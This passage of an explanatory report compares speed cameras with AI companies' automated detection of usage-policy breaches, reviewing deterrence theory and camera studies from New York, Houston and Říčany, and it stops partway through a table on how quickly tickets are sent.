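# Speed cameras as a precedent for detecting AI misuse automatically: does detection reduce harm without certain sanctions?

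## From a recorded violation to a penalty: cameras and AI monitoring compared

A speed camera is a roadside device that measures the speed of passing vehicles and photographs those exceeding a set speed, so that an authority can fine the owner without a police officer stopping the car. AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, similarly use software to scan how people use their models and flag apparent breaches of the usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may use a model for. In New York City, a speeding photograph nearly always leads to a $50 fine if the number plate is legible. The outcome of a flagged conversation is much less certain and may be a warning, a ban, a report to the police or nothing.

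This section uses four terms for the steps from violation to penalty. Detection means that a system records a probable breach of a rule, whether or not anyone hears of it. Attribution means linking the record to a person or organisation that can be held responsible. Notice means telling the offender about the record. A sanction is a penalty that follows, such as a fine, a suspension, an account ban or a prosecution.

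### One speeding car

*N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1180-B* allows New York City to use a speed camera only on days when the device has passed a self-test, and it requires an independent laboratory to check the camera's calibration every year. A properly calibrated camera is accurate to within 1 mph, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Speed Safety Camera Program Planning and Operations Guide* (2023). The state also adds a wide tolerance. The owner owes nothing unless the car was going more than 10 mph over the limit, so a car doing 37 mph past a school where the limit is 25 is fast enough for a penalty. This tolerance lets many speeders escape, but it also means the city gets very few false positives, which are cases where a system flags permitted activity as a violation.

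The camera photographs the rear of the car, and people check the photograph. According to the NYC Comptroller's audit *New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* (2024), a contractor, Verra, first discards photographs of fire engines, ambulances and unreadable plates, and a city technician then reviews the rest. The plate must also match a record at the motor vehicle department.

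Many recorded violations never lead to a penalty. In 2023 reviewers rejected 45% of camera events, up from about 10% when the programme began. *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024), the city transport department's own report, attributes 65% of those rejections to covered, fake or missing plates. The NYC Comptroller found that the city had no way to check Verra's rejections, because it could not see the images and Verra deleted them after 45 days. Auditors examined 195 rejected events, judged 12 of the rejections wrong and could find no supporting records for another 11.

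If the plate is usable, the city bills the registered owner, whoever was driving. Some jurisdictions fine the driver instead, which requires a photograph of the driver's face. The Federal Highway Administration reports that such places have dropped up to 20% of recorded violations because the driver's apparent gender did not match the owner's. New York avoids this problem by holding the owner liable, but the trade-off is a light penalty. The owner's liability is not a conviction, does not go on a driving record and cannot affect insurance. In their essay *AI and Microdirectives*, Schneier and Jon Penney object that such systems presume guilt until the owner names the driver. New York's rule is even stricter, because an owner who lent the car must pay and then try to recover the money from the driver.

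The city mails the owner a notice within 14 business days to state residents and 45 to everyone else. It gives the time and place of the violation, two images, and instructions for contesting it. The fine is a flat $50, plus up to $25 for failing to respond. The City of New York's *School zone speed camera violations* explains that an owner can argue before an administrative judge that, for instance, the camera malfunctioned or the car was stolen. Owners contested just under 3% of notices in 2023. Failing to respond counts as an admission, and by NYC DOT's count 99.7% of notices ended in a finding of liability.

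### One flagged conversation

Detection of misuse on ChatGPT starts with software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. None of these tools measures anything comparable to a car's speed. A user who asks about a local politician's daily movements and, some days later, about weapons might be a journalist or a novelist. OpenAI concedes that automated systems can pick up warning signs "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

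Trained reviewers therefore read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach or pass the case up for closer investigation. This human check matters more here than on the road because of the base rate, the share of all activity that breaks the rule. When that share is tiny, even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. Not every company has a person review each flag, though. According to *Abuse monitoring* from Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, an employee may look at flagged material when the automated review is not confident enough or is unavailable.

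The first step in attribution, linking a conversation to an account, is easy because the user has to log in. Linking the account to a person is harder, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* promises to work out who is behind an operation only "where the evidence allows". The company can still ban an account without knowing who owns it, whereas a speed camera that records an unreadable plate cannot lead to a penalty. But the banned person can come back under another name. OpenAI tries to ban the same user's other accounts and to stop new ones. Coming back this way is one form of substitution, in which an offender moves the same conduct to a place, account or model that nobody watches.

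The penalty depends heavily on what the user did. For ordinary breaches, OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a blocked reply as the typical response, with bans "in a very limited set of circumstances". A warning only notifies the user. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* calls it a chance to adjust, with deactivation possible if the violations continue. For help with violence, the company says it has zero tolerance and aims to revoke access immediately. A user planning an attack and a user generating spam therefore face quite different odds of losing access, and neither can look up those odds. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* reserves the company's right to weigh severity and past violations, and says only that it "may" notify the user. There is no schedule of penalties and no fourteen-day deadline.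 Users can appeal to the company that imposed the sanction.

The last possible step is referral, in which an AI company reports a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI refers users when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It keeps its criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing.

### What deterrence theory predicts

The eighteenth-century philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued that a moderate punishment makes a stronger impression if it is certain. He and Jeremy Bentham gave deterrence theory three variables. Certainty is the probability of a sanction after a violation, severity is how harsh the sanction is, and swiftness is how soon it arrives. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described deterrence as a calculation in which a would-be offender weighs the gain from a crime against the likely punishment. On that view,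 a rare, heavy penalty can deter as much as a frequent, light one.

The evidence favors Beccaria's view. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, reports that the certainty of being caught deters far more than the punishment itself. Nagin's companion review for economists, *Deterrence* (2013), found consistent deterrent effects from changes in police presence and at most modest ones from lengthening already long sentences. In one study, offenders with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third under California's "three strikes" law, but their arrest rates were only about 20% lower than those of a comparable group. In another, Florida teenagers did not measurably reduce their offending on turning 18, when they became liable to adult punishment.

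In *Deterrence*, a later chapter for a volume on criminal justice reform, Nagin argues that certainty has to lead to something unpleasant, though it need not be very unpleasant. He states the principle as certainty of *apprehension*, whatever the consequences, but qualifies it with a randomised trial on people who had not paid court-ordered fines. The imminent threat of even a short spell in jail got them to pay, a result the researchers called "the miracle of the cells".

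He also suggests that apprehension deters so well because an arrest brings shame, family trouble and lost standing before any court has acted. That is a reason to be cautious about applying the finding to automated systems, where only the recipient sees the notice in the post or the warning on a screen. Most of the informal consequences of an arrest are absent, so deterrence depends more on the formal sanction.

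Specialists differ somewhat on swiftness. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin thinks researchers have neglected it and that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, since people like to put off a fine but may prefer to get other punishments over with.

In New York City, the more severe penalty for speeding is the less certain one. A police speeding ticket carries a fine of $90 to $600 for a first offence, plus an $88 surcharge and points on the licence. In the first nine months of 2025, cameras issued nearly 65 speeding tickets for every one from the police, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Super Speeders and Red Light Violators* (2026).

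Sanctions can reduce harm in three ways. General deterrence works on everyone who expects a sanction, including people who have never received one. Specific deterrence leads people who have been sanctioned to offend less afterwards. Incapacitation prevents offenders from acting, whatever their intentions. New York plans to add a form of incapacitation to its speed camera enforcement. From May 2027, notices must warn owners that sixteen speeding findings within twelve months will require them to fit a device that keeps the car within the speed limit, although the city still had no launch date in October 2026, as Streetsblog NYC's *Automated Enforcement* page reported. An account ban is more like that device than a fine, because it works mainly by taking away the means to offend, and it stops working once the user finds another account.

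### The expected penalty

Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is itself a product of conditional probabilities, one for each stage of the process. Applied to automated enforcement, that gives:

**Expected penalty = P(detected) × P(attributed, if detected) × P(sanctioned, if attributed) × cost of the sanction**

New York's figures for 2023 allow a rough estimate of all the factors after the first. Of every 100 camera events, about 55 passed review and about 29 failed because of plate fraud. Excluding the other 16 or so, which failed for reasons such as weather or an emergency vehicle, gives an attribution rate of about 65%. With 99.7% of notices ending in liability and a $50 fine, a recorded violation carried an expected penalty of about $33. Few drivers faced that average, because the expected penalty was close to the full $50 for a driver with a legible plate and close to zero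 for a driver with a fake one.

In a hypothetical example, an AI company's software catches 30% of some kind of misuse. The company can tie 80% of those cases to a user it could act against, but it acts on only 1% of them. Losing the account costs the user $200 in time and disruption.

| Invented case | Detected | Attributed | Sanctioned | Cost of sanction | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
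| Starting point | 30% | 80% | 1% | $200 | $0.48 |
| Detection doubles | 60% | 80% | 1% | $200 | $0.96 |
| Company acts on half of attributed cases | 30% | 80% | 50% | $200 | $24 |
| Sanction becomes fifty times as costly | 30% | 80% | 1% | $10,000 | $24 |

Doubling detection, which might take years of engineering, adds 48 cents to the expected penalty. Acting on half of the cases the company already has multiplies it by fifty. The last two rows have the same expected penalty, so on a strict reading of Becker they would equally deter anyone indifferent to risk. But research on long prison sentences suggests that offenders would respond more to a 12% chance of losing $200 than to a 0.24% chance of losing $10,000.

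The formula has two other limits. It uses true probabilities, whereas people act on what they believe the probabilities to be. Nagin also sees no reason why an equal change at each stage should have an equal effect, because each stage can have its own negative consequences. People may feel a little bad when told they have been caught, even if no penalty follows.

### Four situations

How much detection achieves by itself depends on what offenders know about it and what they expect to follow.

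Sometimes violators are never told that they were detected. A camera records a speeder whose plate is taped over, but no letter comes, so the driver reasonably concludes that the tape works. Detection that violators don't know about cannot deter them, but it can still reduce harm if the operator uses the record to block the conduct directly.

In other cases, people know that a system is recording them and that no penalty will follow. Until August 2022, New York's speed cameras recorded speeding at night and on weekends but could not lawfully generate fines for it. NYC DOT's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2022) shows that a larger share of passing vehicles sped during those hours than when fines applied. This is weak evidence about the effect of penalties, because emptier roads make speeding easier with or without a camera.

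A penalty may also be possible but uncertain, as it normally is for someone who breaks an AI company's usage policy. The user has to guess the odds, and each unpunished violation is a reason to guess lower. In other cases the penalty is nearly certain, as when a working New York camera records a speeding car with a legible plate. Comparing a near-certain penalty with recording that everyone knows carries no penalty comes closest to isolating what the sanction adds.

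### Two kinds of developer

The offender may be a developer rather than a person typing into a chatbot, but "developer" has two meanings. An application developer builds a product on another company's AI model. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* use "developers" in this sense, and warn that anyone who breaks the rules may lose access. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains and releases the model itself. Model developers police application developers by contract and can cut them off, for example for distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. When a model developer is at fault, a regulator or a court has to impose the sanction. If a model developer releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, where the model developer's detection systems record nothing.

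## New York City: speed cameras with fines, and their effect on crashes

New York City combines detection with a near-certain fine, so its results show the effect of the two together. The best evidence comes from *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, PNAS, 2025). The study covers 2,000 cameras installed between 2014 and 2023, using records of 700,000 collisions, 200,000 injuries and 18 million tickets. Collisions fell by 30% and injuries by 16% over the seven months after a camera was installed.

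### Separating the cameras from everything else

Comparing crash totals from two periods cannot separate the effect of speed cameras from that of other changes. Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* (2025) noted that the city recorded 88,613 crashes in the first eleven months of 2023 and 77,855 in the same months of 2025, a fall of 12%, and suggested that cameras could explain it. They may explain some of it, but the city has also introduced a toll for driving into lower Manhattan, lowered speed limits and removed parking spaces that blocked the view at nearly 300 intersections, according to an essay in Vital City by researchers from the PNAS study.

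Before-and-after counts also suffer from regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose an intersection averages ten crashes a year but has fifteen one year, so officials install a camera. The next year there are ten again. A before-and-after study would conclude that the camera cut crashes by a third, even if the camera had no effect. Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, argue that this problem has inflated many estimates, because cities tend to choose dangerous intersections and may choose them just after a bad year.

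Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change on streets that get a camera with the change over the same period on streets that don't:

**Effect of cameras = (change on camera streets) − (change on comparison streets)**

In an invented example, monthly collisions fall from 100 to 70 on streets with new cameras and from 100 to 90 on comparison streets. Something other than the cameras, perhaps better weather, presumably prevented 10 collisions in each group, so the method's estimate of the cameras' effect is 20 fewer collisions a month rather than 30.

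The city could not install 2,000 cameras at once. According to *Speed Cameras*, a smaller analysis of the city's public data by Dratfield and Joyce, the PNAS study compared school zones that already had cameras with zones still waiting for them. If one zone got its camera in 2019 and another in 2021, the second zone's record in 2019 shows what would probably have happened in the first without a camera. Because the city eventually chose both zones, they should be more alike than a camera zone and a random street.

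The method still assumes that collisions in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the cameras. If the city had rushed each camera to a street that had just had a run of crashes, the result would still include some regression to the mean. This is less of a concern with staggered installation than in a simple before-and-after count, but only random assignment would remove it.

The study reports average reductions of 5% a month for collisions and 2.5% a month for injuries. These match its cumulative figures if each month's fall builds on the last, since seven successive falls of 5% leave 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of the original collisions, and seven falls of 2.5% leave about 84% of the injuries. On that reading, a street reaches the full 30% reduction in collisions only in the seventh month, and its collisions over the whole period are about 18% lower than they would have been.

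Speeding fell as well. Tickets rose sharply when a camera went live, dropped by 26.5% from the first month to the second, and by the fifth month were 47.7% below their starting level. This timing matters for the deterrence argument because drivers seem to have needed some weeks to discover the cameras, or to receive a fine, before they slowed down. A second study, described in NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior*, tracked more than 1,800 cameras from 2019 to 2021 and found that crashes fell by 14% and violations by 75%.

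NYC DOT reports an even larger drop, with cameras at the average location issuing 94% fewer violations per day in 2023 than when the programme began in 2014. Drivers who cover their plates also disappear from that count, but they can explain only a little of the drop. The city comptroller found that hidden plates let 22% of offending vehicles escape a ticket in the first half of 2023 (Streetsblog NYC, 2026). Adding those vehicles back still leaves a fall of about 92%.

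Rutgers University's *STUDY* (2025), a summary of the PNAS paper, lists several limits. The research covers one city, where the cameras are only in school zones. The collision data come from police reports, which miss some crashes. The effects were largest in Manhattan and Brooklyn, and in places with heavy traffic and more intense enforcement, so they would probably be smaller in a quiet suburb.

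A more important limit for the question of sanctions is that each street got the camera and the fines together. The study shows that the combination works, but it can't separate the effect of being recorded from the effect of having to pay. A study in the Czech town of Říčany comes closer to separating them by comparing drivers who received a ticket with similar drivers who did not.

### The earlier evidence

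New York's results point in the same direction as almost all earlier findings. Cochrane's *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?* (2010) reviewed 35 studies. Every study that measured average speed found that it fell, and all 28 that measured crashes found fewer after cameras were installed.

| Outcome | Reduction across all studies | Reduction in most studies |
|---|---|---|
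| All crashes near cameras | 8–49% | 14–25% |
| Injury crashes near cameras | 8–50% | Not stated |
| Fatal and serious-injury crashes near cameras | 11–44% | Not stated |
| All crashes over a wider area | 9–35% | 11–27% |
| Fatal and serious-injury crashes over a wider area | 17–58% | 30–40% |

The reviewers judged the studies to be "of overall moderate quality at best". They did not average the results because the studies differed too much in method and setting. They concluded that cameras reduce crashes, but that the size of the reduction was not yet known. None of the research came from a low-income country.

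The agreement among 28 studies would be stronger evidence if their likely errors pointed in different directions. When officials choose camera sites after unusually many crashes, regression to the mean makes the cameras look more effective than they are. Many studies can share this bias, so later work with stronger designs deserves more weight than the small number of papers suggests. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, which used statistical adjustment to estimate a causal effect, put the average reduction at camera sites at up to 15%. This is towards the bottom of the range that Cochrane found in most studies, which is consistent with the older estimates being somewhat too high.

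Cheng, Dong and Pang, in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (2025), found a smaller effect in a large city in southern China. Accidents fell by 8.3% near intersections where the city installed cameras that record continuously and use machine learning to recognise many kinds of violation. The comparison intersections had no camera or only an older type, which takes a picture when a sensor detects one of a few offences. The earlier work they survey includes failures, such as a South Korean city where one study associated red-light cameras with a 53% increase in injury crashes.

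### Why slower traffic means less harm

A car's braking distance and kinetic energy both grow with the square of its speed, so a faster driver is less likely to stop in time and does more damage in a crash. According to a City of New York factsheet (2023), a pedestrian struck at 30 mph is twice as likely to die as one struck at 25 mph, even though the car has only 44% more energy.

Road-safety researchers often describe the effect on a whole road with a power relation, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed. The number of crashes that injure someone changes roughly with the square of average speed, and the number that kill someone changes roughly with the fourth power:

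**Fatal crashes after ÷ fatal crashes before = (average speed after ÷ average speed before)⁴**

If average speed falls by 5%, from 30 mph to 28.5 mph, fatal crashes fall by about 19%, because 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. By the square rule, injury crashes fall by about 10%. A 10% drop in speed, to 27 mph, would cut fatal crashes by about a third.

The studies in Cochrane's review found that cameras lowered average speed by 1% to 15% compared with roads that had none. Under the fourth-power rule, that corresponds to 4% to 48% fewer fatal crashes, which is close to the range the review reports for fatal and serious crashes near cameras. Both ranges are wide, so the match is limited evidence for the rule. The exponent summarizes data from many roads, and later estimates for city streets are lower. Still, the rule explains how a drop of one or two miles per hour, which a driver would barely notice, can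 save lives.

### Houston, where fewer violations did not clearly mean fewer crashes

Cameras also discourage people from running red lights, but this effect is less closely connected to harm. Houston, Texas, began using red-light cameras to fine drivers in 2006 and eventually covered 66 intersections. In November 2010 residents narrowly voted to ban the cameras, against the wishes of the police department and the mayor's office, and the city shut them off immediately.

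Gallagher and Fisher used the vote to get around the problem of how cities choose camera sites. Voters removed all the cameras at once, regardless of how many crashes each intersection had recently had. Using police records from 2003 to 2014, they compared crashes after the removal at the former camera intersections with those at similar intersections that had never had a camera.

After the cameras went dark, angle crashes, in which one car typically hits the side of another crossing its path, rose by 26%. All other crashes fell by 18%. Angle crashes make up only about a third of the total at a typical intersection, so the two changes roughly cancel:

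**(1/3 × 26%) − (2/3 × 18%) ≈ −3%**

The full analysis found the same thing. Total crashes fell by a statistically insignificant 3% once the cameras were off, and injury crashes did not clearly change. A comparison with Dallas, which kept its cameras, gave similar results.

With a fine in place, a driver who would have driven through a yellow light brakes instead, sometimes hard, and the car behind may not stop in time. The driver avoids a fine that is certain by accepting a small extra risk of a rear-end crash. Many of the violations the cameras prevented were also fairly harmless, because most people who run a red light do so just after it changes, before the cross traffic starts to move.

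The evidence that violations fell is strong but comes mostly from outside Houston, because Gallagher and Fisher could get ticket records by intersection for only two years of the city's programme. Tickets at camera intersections in Dallas fell by about 66% from the first year to the second. In an earlier study they cite, observers at eight intersections saw red-light running fall by 67% in the eight months after installation.

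A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that the cameras had no effect, and Houston's may have helped at particular intersections. In *You don’t have to put on the red-light cameras* (Morel 2020), Gallagher said that cameras could still be useful where side-on collisions are frequent year after year. But Houston's programme looked like a success when judged by its tickets, even though the crash data showed no clear benefit. This is less of a concern with speed cameras, because a slower car does less damage in almost any kind of crash. The New York study avoids the problem by counting collisions and injuries directly. If AI companies can report only a fall in flagged conversations, they can't show that harm has fallen too.

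### Slowing down for the camera

One weakness of speed cameras is that drivers learn where they are. Drivers can then brake for a camera and accelerate afterwards, which is a form of substitution. The PNAS study's main result applies to the area within 900 feet of a camera, a distance a car at 25 mph covers in about 25 seconds.

Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues also found reductions in neighbouring areas, but Dratfield and Joyce consider that part of the evidence much weaker. Cochrane's review found that crashes fell across wider areas, which is somewhat reassuring because this could not have happened if cameras merely moved crashes down the road. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that accidents had shifted to places without cameras, and they think drivers who learned about the new cameras became more careful elsewhere too. In Houston, however, Gallagher and Fisher found suggestive evidence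 that a little traffic had moved to intersections without cameras.

Substitution on the road therefore seems real but too small to cancel the benefit. Geography helps limit it, because a driver commuting to work can avoid some cameras but must still use the roads that lead there, and New York now has so many cameras that avoiding them all would be a nuisance.

### Drivers who keep speeding

A small group of drivers keeps speeding despite the fines, and average results hide this. NYC DOT reports that 74% of vehicles that receive any speed-camera violation receive no more than two a year. But more than 12,000 drivers received over 20 in 2023, and they were five times as likely as an ordinary driver to be in a crash that killed or critically injured someone.

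The 74% does not prove that people learn from a ticket, although the city treats it as proof. Someone who drives past a camera twice a year would get few tickets even if the first one had no effect. The same problem applies to Streetsblog NYC's (2026) finding that 86% of vehicles with one to three violations in 2025 got no more.

The group of repeat offenders is growing. By August 2026, the campaign group Transportation Alternatives had counted more than 16,500 drivers with at least 16 speed-camera tickets, already 12% more than in all of 2025 (Robbins 2026, *Even More New Yorkers Are Driving Like Absolute Sociopaths*). The crash-mapping site Crashcount counted about 18,000 such drivers over the twelve months to the end of September 2026 (Kuntzman 2026, *Cycle of Rage*).

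These drivers are hard to reconcile with the theory that certainty matters most. Anyone with 16 tickets in a year knows from experience that the cameras work and the tickets arrive. The sanction is about as certain as a government can make it, and the driver speeds anyway. Sixteen fines cost $800, and the sixteenth is no larger than the first. Police tickets can add up to a licence suspension, but camera tickets don't, because the fine falls on the car's owner and adds no points to anyone's licence. A wealthy driver in a hurry can therefore keep speeding and pay the fines.

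Some owners don't pay their fines. FOX 5 NY's *Report exposes NYC’s top 10 ‘super speeders’ as advocates push crackdown* describes the ten worst offenders of 2024, whom cameras caught an average of 179 times each. Several had paid fines of $10,000 or more, but five owed a combined $97,000. Being found liable does little to penalize a driver until the city collects the money.

Other drivers avoid liability altogether by hiding their plates, and in the first half of 2023 they evaded more than $100 million in fines. Better cameras have since helped, because the weak step was attribution and sharper photographs make more plates readable. The share of unreadable plates fell from about 22% in July 2024 to less than 14% in December 2025, according to Streetsblog NYC. But if a driver uses a fake plate, the ticket can still go to the wrong person or to no one.

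New York has tried once before to add a heavier penalty for repeat offenders. A 2020 city law required anyone with at least 15 violations within a year to complete a safe-driving course, and allowed the city to impound the cars of those who refused. According to the Vital City essay, the city was slow to start, and Mayor Eric Adams's administration enrolled only 1,605 drivers against a target of 5,000. Impoundment was a far more severe penalty than a $50 fine but far less certain, because the city impounded the cars of just 1.7% of those who failed to comply. The programme then expired.

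The state law on speed limiters for repeat offenders, which the governor signed in May 2026, requires the city to set up the programme. *Super-Speeder Law Takes One Big Leap Forward* (Sussman, 2026) describes a City Council bill, introduced in October, that would start the programme on May 26, 2027. The Council had not passed it by late November. Owners who reached 16 tickets would have to fit a limiter to every car they own, normally at their own expense. They would receive three letters with instructions. Those who ignored the letters and got another camera ticket would owe between $1,500 and $2,500, and the state could revoke the car's registration.

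A working speed limiter doesn't require persuading the driver, so it can restrain people whom fines have failed to deter. But the plan depends on owners obeying a letter, and the earlier programme failed at that step. About 32% of drivers with more than 16 tickets have out-of-state plates. The bill covers them, but New York cannot revoke a registration that another state issued, and the city has not yet said how it would make those drivers comply. The device must also have a button that lets the driver temporarily override the limit, and officials have not decided for how long or by how much.

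## Říčany, Czech Republic: what a ticket adds to being recorded

In Říčany, a town of 16,000 people just outside Prague, speed cameras record every passing car, but only cars going well over the limit get a ticket. Researchers can therefore compare drivers who were recorded and fined with similar drivers who were recorded but not notified. Dušek and Traxler made this comparison in *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020), using 26 million rides by more than 1.3 million cars between 2014 and 2018.

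The town put the cameras on five commuter roads, four with a limit of 50 km/h (31 mph) and one with a limit of 40. A camera at each end of a stretch of several hundred metres records each car, and the system calculates the car's average speed from the time in between. The cameras are visible, but they don't flash and no sign warns of them, so drivers don't know they've been caught until the letter comes.

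The fine is 900 crowns (about $39), or 1,900 crowns (about $82) for a more serious offence. It doesn't rise for repeat offenders, insurers don't hear about it, and nobody loses a licence. A ticket therefore doesn't change the penalty for speeding again. On Becker's view of deterrence, a perfectly informed driver would treat the fine as money already lost and drive as before. If drivers slow down anyway, they have probably learned something from the ticket about the odds of a fine.

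### Either side of the cutoff

The local police sent tickets only to cars going at least 14 km/h over the limit, that is, at 64 km/h or more on most of these roads, and never announced that threshold. This allowed Dušek and Traxler to use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff for receiving a treatment. Suppose one car's fastest ride is 13.8 km/h over the limit and another's is 14.2. The two drivers have behaved almost identically and both are in the records, but only the second gets a letter and a fine. If their driving then diverges, the ticket is the likely cause. Regression to the mean should affect both drivers about equally, because each has just had an unusually fast ride.

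For each car, Dušek and Traxler took the fastest ride from the first four months in which it appeared. They then followed the car for four months, starting when the town began sending tickets for the day of that ride. The comparison would fail if careful drivers had stayed just under the cutoff, but cars did not cluster there. Cars on either side of the cutoff also came from similar regions and used the roads about equally often.

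Crossing the cutoff did not guarantee a ticket for every later ride. Emergency vehicles were exempt, and some rides took place before the letter arrived. The share of rides made after a ticket therefore jumped by about 79 percentage points at the cutoff instead of 100, which calls for a correction:

**Effect of a ticket = (change in speeding at the cutoff) ÷ (change in the share of rides made after a ticket)**

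The share of later rides that broke the speed limit was 8.1 percentage points lower for cars just above the cutoff than for cars just below it. Dividing by 0.79 gives an effect of about 10 points, and the study's full model estimates 9.5 points.

### What changed after a ticket

Cars just below the cutoff later broke the limit on about 30% of their rides, and a ticket cut that to about 20%. Rides fast enough for a ticket fell by 70%, from 0.7% of all rides to 0.2%. Average speed fell by only 3.2%, though it fell more on each car's fastest rides. Under the fourth-power rule, a 3.2% fall across all traffic would mean about 12% fewer fatal crashes. But fewer than 50,000 of the 1.3 million cars got a ticket, and the study did not count crashes, so New York remains the better evidence on harm.

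Drivers who were recorded well over the limit but got no ticket kept speeding on nearly a third of their rides. Those who eventually got a ticket had been driving gradually faster beforehand, which would make sense if each unpunished ride made them a little bolder.

To see how long the effect lasted, Dušek and Traxler compared each ticketed car with its own earlier driving. Most of the drop in speeding came in the first week after the letter arrived, and it showed no sign of fading over two years. The two-year figure comes from 4,291 cars that kept using these roads, some of which got a second ticket in the meantime. The cameras also remained as a reminder.

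After a ticket, drivers also slowed down on the other camera roads, by about the same proportion as on the road where they were ticketed. The evidence on unwatched roads is much thinner and comes from a single 1,080-metre stretch between two camera zones, with a traffic light on the way. Ticketed drivers did not speed up there to make up lost time, and may have slowed slightly, but few cars made the trip and the estimates are imprecise. These results make it less likely that drivers moved much of their speeding to unwatched roads, but don't rule it out.

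Tickets also reduced speeding among drivers who hadn't received one. In lines of three cars, a ticket to the first driver cut that car's speeding rate by 7.4 percentage points and the rates of the two cars stuck behind it by more than 5 points each.

### Coarse updating

Dušek and Traxler describe two ways drivers could learn from a ticket. Under fine-grained updating, a driver ticketed at 66 km/h concludes that 66 is too fast and tries 62. When no ticket comes, the driver tries other speeds and eventually works out where tickets begin. If most drivers did this, their speeds would bunch just under that threshold, 64 km/h. Under coarse updating, the driver concludes that any speed above the limit is likely to bring a fine, and so stays under 50.

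Most drivers seem to have taken a ticket as a sign that speeding in general is punished, without learning the exact cutoff for tickets. Rides between 7 and 14 km/h over the limit never led to a ticket, yet they fell by about half, much like rides between 14 and 21 km/h over. Drivers mostly shifted to speeds a few km/h below the limit, and they did not start to cluster just under the cutoff over time.

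This is why an undisclosed cutoff can strengthen compliance. If Říčany announced that tickets start at 64, a driver could do 63 without worrying. Drivers respond to thresholds they know about. *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?* (Kaila, 2026) cites German research in which drivers bunched just below the speeds at which fines increased under a simple, stable schedule. New York, unlike Říčany, states its 10 mph tolerance in the law.

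The advantage of secrecy is an inference, because Říčany never published the speed at which tickets begin. It also depends on having a clear rule. A driver who doesn't know that speed still knows that 50 km/h is safe from a ticket, whereas someone unsure what an AI company's usage policy permits has no such limit to follow.

### Drivers who responded less

About 17.5% of ticketed cars got a second ticket. In the ten weeks after the first one, these cars' speeding rate fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the average ticketed car. Their rate fell more after the second ticket, by about 7 points, but they still broke the limit on 20% of their rides.

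Dušek and Traxler suggest that these drivers were fine-grained updaters, who made a small adjustment and got caught again. That may be right, but selecting drivers who reoffended will always produce a group that slowed down less, whatever their reasoning. The study also excludes the most extreme offences, more than about 40 km/h over the limit, because the authorities handle those differently, so it provides little evidence about people like New York's worst repeat offenders.

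Drivers of company cars responded more slowly to tickets than drivers of private ones. For the first few weeks, their speeding rate fell by about 2 percentage points less, and then the gap shrank. A company may pay the fine without telling the employee who was driving, or may take a while to identify them. Notifying the legally responsible party is of limited use if the notice doesn't reach the driver.

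### Larger fines

At 23 km/h over the limit, the fine rises from 900 to 1,900 crowns. Dušek and Traxler repeated their comparison at this second cutoff, where drivers on both sides get a ticket and only the amount differs. The larger fine had no statistically significant extra effect on the average car.

In the Hertie School press release *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers* (2020), Traxler said that the amount of the fine was not important. That claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The second comparison used about 16,000 cars, against 225,000 at the first cutoff, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the road ahead was fairly clear and speeding was easy, the larger fine seemed to cut the speeding rate by another 8 points. Dušek and Traxler's *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2022), the journal version, more cautiously reports a "small but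 imprecisely estimated additional effect".

The gap between the two fines was also only about $43, and results from Finland suggest that larger gaps have more effect. Finnish speeding fines depend on income once a driver is more than 20 km/h over the limit. Kaila found that raising fines by an average of €200 reduced reoffending by 15% over the next six months. The effect was close to zero for the poorest quarter of drivers, whose fines rose by about €50, and roughly twice the average for the richest quarter, whose fines rose by about €500. The Finnish and Czech results are compatible, since an extra $43 may be too little to notice.

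The Finnish effect appeared only among people who had already received the larger fine, and it was no longer statistically significant after a year. Drivers did not bunch below the 20 km/h threshold, even those who stood to lose hundreds of euros by crossing it. Most of them probably didn't know, or didn't think about, how the system worked until they were fined.

Larger fines are also slightly harder to collect. Traxler and Dušek (2025) found in *Fines, nonpayment, and revenues* that raising a speeding fine by 10% lowered the share of people who paid on time by 1.2 percentage points.

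### Faster tickets

The same cameras allowed a rare test of whether the speed of punishment matters. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) first used unplanned delays. In 2014 the town had to hold back tickets while it waited for the national police to approve each camera, and in 2015 a new camera zone produced so many cases that the typical ticket went out 90 days late. Then, from October 2015 to January 2017, the researchers had the town's software put each day's offences in random order. About 30% of tickets went out within four days and nearly all the rest within four weeks.

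The researchers also asked about 200 economists and criminologists who had published on crime to predict how much sending a ticket sooner or later would change its effect. The experts knew that a ticket sent after one to two weeks cut the speeding rate by 10 points.

| Ticket sent | Experts' average prediction | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Within 4 days | Drop 5.6 points larger | Drop 0.4 points larger (random order) |
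| After 4–8 weeks | Drop 3.4 points smaller | Drop 0.1 points larger (backlog) |

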